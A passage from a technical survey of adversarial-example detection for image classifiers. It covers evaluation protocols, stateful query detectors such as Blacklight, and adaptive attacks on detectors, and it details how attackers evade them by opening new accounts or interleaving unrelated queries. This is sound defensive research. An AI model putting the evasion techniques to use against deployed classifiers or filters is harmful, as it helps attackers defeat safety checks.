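1. Choose attacks that differ in access and in where they stop. A basic set could include PGD with cross-entropy and Gini losses, FAB, Square and HopSkipJump.
2. Run each attack separately on the same images, all of which the classifier labels correctly beforehand.
3. Give fixed-budget attacks the same norm and budget, and repeat the test at several budgets. For minimum-norm attacks, report the perturbation sizes and the lead of the wrong class. For query attacks, also report the number of queries.
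4. Count only altered images that fool the classifier, and state how many each attack produced. Also report results on the images that every attack managed to alter successfully, so that differences in success rate don't distort the comparison.
5. Set one cut-off on separate clean images, for example at a 1% false positive rate, and keep it for every attack.
6. Keep the tested attacks out of the detector's training data and out of any tuning. If the detector needs attacked images for training, leave out one kind of attack at a time and test on that kind.
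7. Report the detection rate for every attack, the lowest of these rates, and the share of images on which the detector flags all successful versions.

The fourth step can change a result considerably. AutoAttack fools the adversarially trained network in the table on only 431 of 1,000 images, so without this step most of the test images would not be successful attacks.

The sixth step should cover each attack's perturbation budget and loss as well as its name. Training on PGD at 32/255 does little to prepare a detector for PGD at 2/255, and a detector trained on PGD with cross-entropy loss may miss PGD with Gini impurity.

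The two worst-case figures in the last step, the lowest detection rate for any one attack and the share of images on which the detector catches every attack, can differ. Suppose that, on images where all four attacks succeed, a detector catches 95% of PGD images, 60% of FAB images, 90% of Square images and 70% of HopSkipJump images. The lowest rate is 60%, which applies when an attacker chooses the best single attack in advance. The detector could catch all four attacks on as many as 60% of the images, if it misses the other attacks only on images where it also misses FAB, or on as few as 15%, if it never misses more than one attack on the same image.

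The second figure, which MEAD uses, is appropriate when an attacker can submit several versions of an image and needs only one to get through. It understates the protection a detector gives if the defender blocks the attacker after the first alarm. It can also overstate that protection, because Granese and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

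## Can query-based attacks be caught while they are running?

An attacker using HopSkipJump usually sends the classifier hundreds or thousands of images, many of them nearly identical, before the attack returns its final image. Stateful detectors look for this series of queries.

Score-based and decision-based attacks both produce such a series because they learn by trial which changes help. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a pattern of spreading and advancing, in which the attacker tries many variants of the current image, moves to a better one and repeats the process. In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight such attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found that consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together in L2 distance than random pairs of clean images.

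A single query shows none of this. The model labels many of HopSkipJump's probes correctly, so they aren't adversarial examples. *AdvQDet* (2024) argues that single-image detectors, built mostly for white-box attacks, cannot be used on these intermediate queries.

### An early detector that makes attackers change accounts

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that keeps a history of each user's queries. A small neural network turns every image into 256 numbers, which change little when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or brightened. The detector uses these numbers to compute the average distance between each new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average falls below a threshold, the defender closes the account and clears its history. The threshold would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10 training images arriving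 in random order.

Chen and colleagues tested two label-only attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. NES, which estimates gradients from random probes, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, so the protection comes from the attacker's cost of opening hundreds or thousands of accounts.

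Both results equal one alarm per 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison, so it raised alarms almost as soon as it could. But the number of accounts an attacker needs then depends only on the number of queries. Li and colleagues measured about 1,200 queries for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, which would take about 24 accounts at the same rate.

Clearing the history also lets the attacker get answers to about 50 queries for every one the detector flags. In an earlier version of *Blacklight* (2020), Li and colleagues let attackers open a new account after each alarm. The detector flagged at most 1.8% of their queries, and 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. Chen and colleagues had assumed that each account would use up one of the attacker's resources, such as a valid credit card or phone number.

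### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight ignores accounts and compares each query with everything the service has received since it last cleared its records, perhaps a day or two earlier. Comparing one ImageNet image with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on Li and colleagues' server, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

1. Round. Add a secret random offset to each pixel value, then round to steps of 50 brightness levels. Most tiny changes disappear.
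2. Cut. Write the image as one long row of values and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Hash. Turn each run into a number with a one-way function. Identical runs give the same number, and different runs give unrelated ones.
4. Select. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Match. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of these numbers with any stored fingerprint.

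If two queries differ by one brightness level in every value, each value has about a 2% chance of rounding differently, so a run of 20 values has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of staying the same. The two fingerprints should then share about 33 of their 50 numbers, which is enough for a match. The fingerprints of two unrelated photographs share very few numbers.

With this cut-off, Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of images in four standard test sets. When it refused every query it flagged, none of the eight attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

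### Are score-based attacks easier to catch?

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for five of the attacks, with CIFAR-10 before the slash and ImageNet after it. ECO is a score-based attack that doesn't estimate gradients.

| Attack | Access | Queries needed without Blacklight | Queries before detection | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, score version | Class scores | 12,621 / 11,201 | 2 / 2 | 98% / 99% |
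| ECO | Class scores | 16,887 / 11,304 | 2 / 2 | 99% / 99.6% |
| NES, label version | Labels | 67,126 / 63,492 | 2 / 2 | 99% / 98% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 1,205 / 12,402 | 7 / 7 | 97% / 99% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 6,082 / 67,356 | 25 / 42 | 64% / 95% |

The two versions of NES search in much the same way, and hiding the class scores made the attack more than five times as long. Across different attacks, the search method matters more. HopSkipJump needed less than a tenth as many queries on CIFAR-10 as either score-based attack. However, it had a generous perturbation budget, with an L2 size of about 2.8. That is five times the median after 1,000 queries in the earlier HopSkipJump table.

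Blacklight detected both versions of NES by the second query, so the attacker's access doesn't explain the timing either. HopSkipJump probably takes longer to detect because it starts with a binary search between two different pictures, and the gap between queries must halve six times to reach 1/64 of the original distance. The label version of NES also starts from a different picture, but it immediately sends clusters of near-copies.

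Whether the attacker gets scores or only labels seems to matter more when queries are compared across the whole attack. In the 2020 version of the Blacklight paper, Li and colleagues kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each attack. Blacklight still detected ECO every time and the score version of NES 95% of the time. It detected HopSkipJump 91% of the time, the Boundary Attack 48% and the label version of NES 31%. The score-based attacks stay close to the original image throughout, while the label-only attacks start from another image and move towards the original, so their widely spaced queries have less in common.

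### How the queries change

Legitimate users also send near-identical queries, such as successive camera frames. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes the resulting trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compare the changes between queries instead of the images. For three consecutive queries x₁, x₂ and x₃, they compute the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

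delta similarity = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖), with δ₁ = x₂ − x₁ and δ₂ = x₃ − x₂

HopSkipJump's probes add random vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same image. With thousands of pixel values, these vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length. If that length is 1, the changes between successive probes, u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, each have a length of about √2 and their dot product is about −1, so their delta similarity is about −0.5. The score version of NES sends its probes in pairs, so x + u₁ and x − u₁ are followed by x + u₂, which starts the next pair. The changes are −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂, and their delta similarity is about −2 / (2√2), or −0.71.

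Unrelated photographs also average about −0.5, for much the same reason. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* reports a mean of −0.494 for clean CIFAR-10 images. But the values for clean images have a standard deviation of about 0.39, while an attack's values cluster at one or a few points. The detector therefore makes a histogram of the latest 256 values, and a small neural network classifies it as clean traffic or one of six attacks.

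Park and colleagues trained the network on attacks against one CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on others. SimBA, Sign-Opt and Sign-Flip are also query attacks.

| Attack | Access | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: correctly named | ImageNet: detected | ImageNet: correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Class scores | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SimBA | Class scores | 100% | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
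| HopSkipJump | Labels | 99.99% | 98.1% | 100% | 90.7% |
| Sign-Opt | Labels | 100% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 62.5% |
| Sign-Flip | Labels | 100% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 93.7% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 88.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified SimBA as a different attack but still detected that an attack was under way, which is all a defender needs to block it. Two attacks were absent from its training data, and it detected both every time.

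On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, Blacklight flagged 24% of the Boundary Attack's queries, compared with 64% in Li and colleagues' own test. The comparison between the two detectors probably favors the newer one, because it evaluates a window of 256 values while Blacklight evaluates each query. Flagging one query in four would still expose the attack quickly.

The false alarm rate on shuffled photographs was 0.03% or less. On aerial infrared images, it was 1.3% for the new detector and 17% for Blacklight. Successive film frames remained a problem for both, with rates of 18% for the new detector and 25% for Blacklight.

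The detector compares consecutive queries, so unrelated images between attack queries disturb the pattern. An attacker can add such images deliberately, and on a busy service other customers' images will also arrive between the attack queries. Detection stayed at 100% with up to 1.5 unrelated images per attack query, but fell to about 80% with two and almost to zero with ten.

To counter this, Park and colleagues add a screener that reduces each image to a 32-by-32 outline and passes it on only if it resembles a recent query. With ten unrelated images per attack query, this raised detection to between 99.2% and 99.95% for four attacks. However, the screener has to compare images, which the original method avoided. It also passes on similar images, the kind of traffic that caused the 18% false alarm rate, and they report only detection rates for the combination, not false alarms.

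### Adding the history of class scores

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang try to separate attacks from harmless near-copies by looking at the class probabilities, or "soft labels", that the classifier returns.

The first phase resembles Blacklight, with coarser and partly random rounding, and collects similar queries into groups. Its cut-off is deliberately loose. Once a group has 15 queries, the second phase takes the class predicted for the first image and follows that class's probability through the group. An attacker chooses queries using earlier answers, so the probabilities should depend on one another over time. The Ljung–Box test measures this:

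Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries and rₖ is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart. A large Q is unlikely if the order is random. For 15 queries, using only k = 1, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6, and a value at least that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 gives Q = 1.6, for which the chance is about 20%. The detector flags a group when this chance is below 2.5%.

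Lee and colleagues set the cut-offs for both phases using the Square attack, then tested five attacks. They mixed the first 50 queries from each of 20 runs into 7,000 clean images, 2,000 of them camera stills. The table shows the detection rate followed by the false positive rate. "HopSkipJump, mixed" is a variant designed to evade Blacklight.

| Attack | Access | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Blacklight on ImageNet |
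|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Class scores | 100% / 0% | 100% / 3% | 94% / 37% |
| SimBA | Class scores | 100% / 0% | 100% / 7% | 87% / 46% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 100% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 98% / 37% |
| HopSkipJump, mixed | Labels | 100% / 0% | 100% / 7% | 91% / 41% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 98% to 100% across both datasets / 0% | 98% / 9% | 83% / 49% |

The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate of at most 6%, but that is the average on ImageNet, and the rate reached 9% in the Boundary Attack test. If 1% of queries came from attacks, a 6% rate would mean that only about 14% of alarms were real. Ordinary traffic may contain fewer near-copies than this test did, which would lower the false positive rate. On average, the detector identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

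Shuffling the camera stills removed any gradual change in the scene, which made the second phase's task easier. In a separate test that kept the stills in order, the detector flagged none of 100 sequences on either dataset, while Blacklight flagged all 100 on one and 96 on the other. Tuning Blacklight removed those false alarms, but it then caught only 53 of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 of 100 on ImageNet.

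The second phase still works when users receive only labels, because the defender runs the classifier and sees every probability. This is why the method works against HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. An outside company that checks queries for a service, as Falcon's designers envisage, might see only the labels. It could still group similar images, but it would lose the test that clears harmless camera footage.

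HopSkipJump's later queries may be harder to detect with this test. While estimating a gradient, the attack sends probes that don't depend on one another, so their probabilities could look random. The first 50 queries include the opening binary search, in which each query depends on the previous answer. Park and colleagues' detector responds to the independent probes, so the two methods may detect different parts of the same attack.

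### Attacks that leave no history

A stateful detector can't detect gradient-based attacks that run on a private copy of the model, or transfer attacks that never query the target. Chen and colleagues say so, and Li and colleagues leave substitute-model attacks out of scope. Some substitute-model attackers query the target to collect training data, but they can use varied images instead of near-copies.

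Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of transferred FGSM images from 74% to 14% but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

If a finished adversarial example arrives after the service has cleared its records of earlier queries, there is also nothing to match it against. A detector that checks each image on its own, such as Falcon, might still catch it.

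Detectors catch only some very short attacks. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the exact gradients but sent every intermediate image to the target. PGD then took about three queries on average, and Blacklight detected it 81% of the time. The 2026 detector needs 15 similar queries before its second phase begins. Square often succeeds in fewer, so many of its attacks would finish before that phase.

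Attackers have evaded several stateful detectors, including Blacklight, by adapting their queries to them. Lee and colleagues reply that evading the first phase of their detector requires perturbations so large that they defeat the purpose of the attack.

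## What is left when the attacker knows about the detector?

An attacker who knows about a detector can treat it and the classifier as a single system. The system's possible outputs are the ten CIFAR-10 classes and "rejected". An attack on the cat photograph fails if the output is "cat" or "rejected" and succeeds if it is any other class.

The detection rates in earlier sections were mostly measured against attackers who didn't know about the detector. They are upper limits for an attacker who does know, because that attacker can always use an ordinary attack instead.

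With s for the detection score and τ for the cut-off, a minimum-norm attack on the whole system has this form:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the class of x + δ being wrong and s(x + δ) ≤ τ

A fixed-budget attack usually merges the two goals into one number, where λ is the weight on evading the detector:

maximise loss(x + δ) − λ · s(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

All three attack families can pursue these goals. A gradient-based attacker also needs the gradient of s, or an approximation to it. A score-based attacker can use the detection score if the system returns it, or discard any trial image that the detector rejects. HopSkipJump needs only a yes-or-no answer to each query, so a label-only attacker can count "rejected" as a failure, just like "cat". The search can start from an ordinary bird photograph, which the detector will normally accept. This works only if the service reveals its rejections.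 If it returns a normal label and alerts only its staff, the label-only attacker can't tell which images the detector caught.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner took ten detectors from seven recent papers and designed an attack for each. Where the detector was a separate neural network, they turned "rejected" into an ordinary class by giving it a logit of its own:

logit for "rejected" = (d + 1) × highest class logit

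Here d is the detector's output, which is positive when it classifies the image as adversarial. If the highest class logit is 10 and d is 0.2, the logit for "rejected" is 12 and the image is rejected. If d is −0.2, that logit is 8 and the image passes. The usual Carlini–Wagner attack can then search for the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong class a higher logit than every other class, including "rejected".

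The table shows how much larger the average perturbation had to be for some detectors. Kernel density and dropout are the two parts of the KD+BU detector in the eight-detector comparison.

| Detector | Dataset | L2 size without the detector | L2 size with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that sees the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
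| Separate network that sees inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Blurring the image | MNIST | 2.05 | No increase |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

The only large increases are in the last three rows. On MNIST, people could begin to notice changes of that size, but on CIFAR-10 even the fivefold increase was invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. Because the dropout detector switches off random units, an attacker has to find an image that fools many versions of the network at once.

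Several detectors failed even before the attacker adapted to them. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images had a higher kernel density than the originals, so they looked more normal by that measure. Another detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels are almost always zero and attacks usually change them, but an attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged.

### What would a robust detector imply?

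*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a detector that is robust at one perturbation size can build a classifier that is robust at half that size. This gives a reason to doubt very strong detection claims.

Here, a system is "robust" if it classifies the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered image within distance ε. This standard is stricter than MEAD's worst-case rule, which covers only the attacks the evaluators ran.

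Suppose a detector meets this standard on the cat photograph at an L-infinity distance of 8/255. The new classifier receives a version that an attacker has changed by up to 4/255, and works as follows:

1. Run the original system. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within 4/255 of the image for one that the system accepts, and return that label.

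The search always finds an image, because the original photograph is within 4/255 of the attacked image and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within 4/255 of the attacked image, so by the triangle inequality it is at most 8/255 from the original. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the answer must be "cat". The new classifier is therefore correct under any attack within 4/255.

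The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The search in the second step is far too slow to run on a real network, so the result doesn't provide a practical classifier. But the search needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classification more than a shortage of computing power does. Nobody has yet shown how to make a classifier more robust by letting it run for an extremely long time.

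The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at 4/255, a defender can build a slow detector robust at 8/255 by rejecting any image whose predicted label changes under some perturbation of size at most 4/255. This detector is an idealised version of the counter-attack detectors described earlier. Its drawback is that it also rejects clean images within 4/255 of a decision boundary.

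### Checking published claims

To compare detectors with classifiers, Tramèr converted their published error rates into a lower bound:

accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − classifier's error rate − false positive rate − share of attacks missed

One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have a 5% classification error, a 20% false positive rate and a 19% miss rate at an L2 budget of 4. Those figures imply at least 56% accuracy with detection. This in turn implies that a slow classifier exists with at least 56% accuracy under attack at a budget of 2, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

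Of 14 detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier better than the best known at the time. They include five that appear in earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| KD+BU | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
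| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |

The published measurements can still be correct, because most of the studies tested particular attacks that took no account of the detector, and a detector can catch those without being robust in the strict sense. But the comparison makes it implausible that such results show protection against every attack within the budget. Robust classifiers have also improved since 2021, so checking a new detector requires current figures in the last column.

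Detectors and classifiers have similar proven accuracy when the detector's perturbation budget is twice the classifier's. One classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and one detector has a proven accuracy of 37% at 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the accuracies fall to 33% and 32%.

The theorem covers systems that judge one image at a time, and perturbations measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It therefore doesn't apply directly to stateful detectors or to adversarial patches, which researchers usually measure by area.

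### Adaptive tests from 2026

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests displacement detectors for image-and-text models such as CLIP. The detectors compare an image's embedding, the list of numbers the model computes for it, with the embeddings of a batch of clean images. One version uses the average distance to the nearest neighbours and another uses LID.

The adaptive attacker has white-box access to the model and knows how the detector computes its score, but uses a different batch of clean images from the defender's. The attack raises its usual loss while lowering the detection score. The table shows AUROC on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, for an attack that changes only the image. ALBEF and TCL are two other image-and-text models.

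| Model | Neighbour distance: unaware | Neighbour distance: informed | LID: unaware | LID: informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, but these results don't support that conclusion for neighbour distance, which falls from nearly perfect to little or no better than chance. LID holds up better, especially on a second dataset, COCO, where it scores 0.84 to 0.93 against the same informed attack. LID's score of 0.32 on one version of CLIP means attacked images usually looked more normal to it than clean ones.

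Some of the LID results also suggest that the adaptive attack was weak. In attacks on ALBEF's combined representation of image and text, LID's AUROC on Flickr30k rose from 0.74 to 0.90 when the attacker took the detector into account. An informed attacker could have used the ordinary attack instead, so the relevant figure is at most 0.74. The detector settings for ALBEF and TCL differed between the main and adaptive tests, which may explain part of the rise.

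Both kinds of adaptive attack the study describes use gradients, so neither relies on labels alone. The image attacks limit the perturbation to 8/255 instead of minimizing it.

#### A detector for whole batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that tests whether a batch of queries, taken as a whole, differs from a reference set of clean images. The detector combines a displacement measure, which compares how widely the two groups' features are spread, with a stability measure, which compares how the features respond to random noise. A clean batch has at most a 5% chance of setting off an alarm.

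The table shows how often each test flagged batches containing only PGD images, at a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. In each row, the informed attacker had white-box access and also tried to lower that row's measure.

| Test | 10 images: unaware | 10 images: informed | 50 images: unaware | 50 images: informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
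| USAD, both combined | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The attacker could easily disguise the spread of features, but the response to noise changed much less. The two together were harder to evade than either alone.

Detection was weaker against a minimum-norm attack. When Zhou and colleagues ran an adaptive version of Carlini–Wagner with zero confidence, the perturbations had an average L2 norm of only 0.07, and USAD flagged 45% of batches of 50 images. The noise test alone flagged 42%, and a recent detector that judges images one at a time flagged none. The comparison doesn't give the attack's success rate, and images that failed to fool the classifier could have lowered all three figures. Even so, USAD's detection rate was 100% against one informed attacker and 45% against another, although both had full gradients. Neither attack was label-only.

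An informed attacker could also evade a batch detector without extra computation, by hiding a few adversarial images among normal ones. With ordinary PGD at 8/255, USAD flagged 65% of batches of 50 when 10% of the images were adversarial, and 15% when 5% were. At 2%, it flagged batches no more often than it flagged clean ones.

Larger batches help, but only up to a point. With n reference images and m queries, the test's strength depends on an effective sample size of

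nm / (n + m)

Halving the share of adversarial images requires roughly four times the effective sample size to keep the same detection rate. With 100 reference images, the effective sample size can never exceed 100, however many queries arrive. Even with batches of 1,000 images, USAD flagged only 40% of batches when 5% of the images were adversarial, and 11% when 2% were.

#### Moving a detector to a new classifier

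*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) studies what happens to a detector when the defender replaces the classifier. The detector learns how activations from four stages of the network normally relate to one another. When the classifier changes, most of the detector stays fixed, and the defender retrains only the parts that translate the new classifier's activations.

All the attacks in the main evaluation are informed, with white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. They use the joint fixed-budget objective, with equal weight on fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. GraphRectify's AUROC averaged 0.88 over three datasets and three changes of classifier, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. With a fixed cut-off, GraphRectify was right on 71% of inputs. The attacks lowered the classifier's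 accuracy from 85% to 9%.

It is less clear that they did their best to evade the detector:

| Attack | Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.84 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.87 |
| Carlini–Wagner style | 40 | 0.89 |
| APGD style | 100 | 0.91 |

AUROC rises down the table, whereas it should fall if extra steps helped the attacker evade the detector. One possible reason is that later steps push the image deeper into the wrong class, making it easier to detect. The rise is only a warning sign, because the attacks also differ in other ways and FGSM may have fooled the classifier less often.

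Vashagh and Razavi-Far acknowledge that their results cover one type of perturbation and a fixed set of attacks. They tested no label-only attack. They also tested no minimum-norm attack, since their version of Carlini–Wagner uses the same fixed budget as PGD.

### The case for an imperfect detector

Defenders can reply that few real attackers have the detector's parameters. Some attackers, like those in NIST's phishing example, don't optimise at all. A detector that stops them is useful even if a researcher with full access could defeat it.

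Carlini and Wagner tested partial knowledge by letting the attacker train a substitute model on different data. Against the classifier with an extra "adversarial" class, the attack on MNIST still worked 98% of the time, with an average L2 distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of transfer attack without a detector. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one with full access. Against the dropout detector, 90% of adversarial images transferred to an unseen network, and making the perturbations 15% larger raised this to 98%.

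Keeping the detector's parameters secret added little protection in these tests. Keeping the classifier secret seems to have mattered more, because an attacker needed an average change of 5.1 to fool the undefended network when working through a substitute model, compared with 2.05 when using the network's own gradients.

Defenders can also argue that a detector is worthwhile if it makes an attack harder, even if it doesn't stop it. Dropout forced attackers to make changes five times as large on CIFAR-10, and Falcon still caught two-thirds of PGD images from attackers who had optimised against it. Stateful detectors may force attackers to use more queries or accounts.

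A larger perturbation can help a different detector. In the earlier linear example, a displacement detector had an AUROC of 0.62 against a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.22. Its AUROC would be 0.94 at 1.1, the size that dropout forced the attacker to use. An attacker who knew about both detectors would optimise against both, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

The larger change needed to evade the detector may stop some attackers but not others. Someone who needs the change to be invisible may give up at a size that would be acceptable to someone trying to get a banned image past an automatic filter.

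### Was the attack simply too weak?

When an adaptive attack fails, the detector may be robust or the attack may be poor. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the dropout-based detector left 60% of the images detected, which would have made it look fairly robust if they had stopped there. After they redesigned the objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, published a test for weak attacks in 2022. It plants an adversarial example and then checks whether the attack can find it:

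1. Choose a clean image and draw many random variations well inside the perturbation budget. Label them all "normal".
2. Draw one or more variations at the very edge of the budget and label them "adversarial".
3. Keep the original network but replace its last layer with one that separates the two groups perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the clean image.

At least one adversarial example now exists within the budget, so a strong attack should find one. Zimmermann and colleagues repeat this for many images and require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. They also try random guessing, because a high success rate is little evidence of a strong attack if guessing works almost as well.

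A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector must accept the planted example. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, since the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial setting. The inverted version therefore reverses the detector's decisions and plants an example that the detector would normally reject, so the attack has to find such an image. An attack that properly uses information about the detector should pass both versions.

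The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences, including all three that used detectors. For one of these three, the original attack targeted only the classifier, and it found the planted example 26% of the time in the regular version of the test and 63% in the inverted version. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that also made the image's internal features resemble those of a normal image from another class. The new attack scored 99% on the test and cut the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

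Zimmermann and colleagues also tested FAB on a defence without a detector, where it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.7%. The original PGD attack had left accuracy at 32%, and APGD left it at 8%. When they made the planted examples harder to find, FAB still found all of them, while the other two attacks began to miss some.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because random guessing also succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the researchers had aimed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected mistakes the classifier had already made.

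The test doesn't depend on how an attack gets its information, so researchers could also use it to check an adaptive version of HopSkipJump that counts "rejected" as a failure. None of the adaptive results above come from such an attack.
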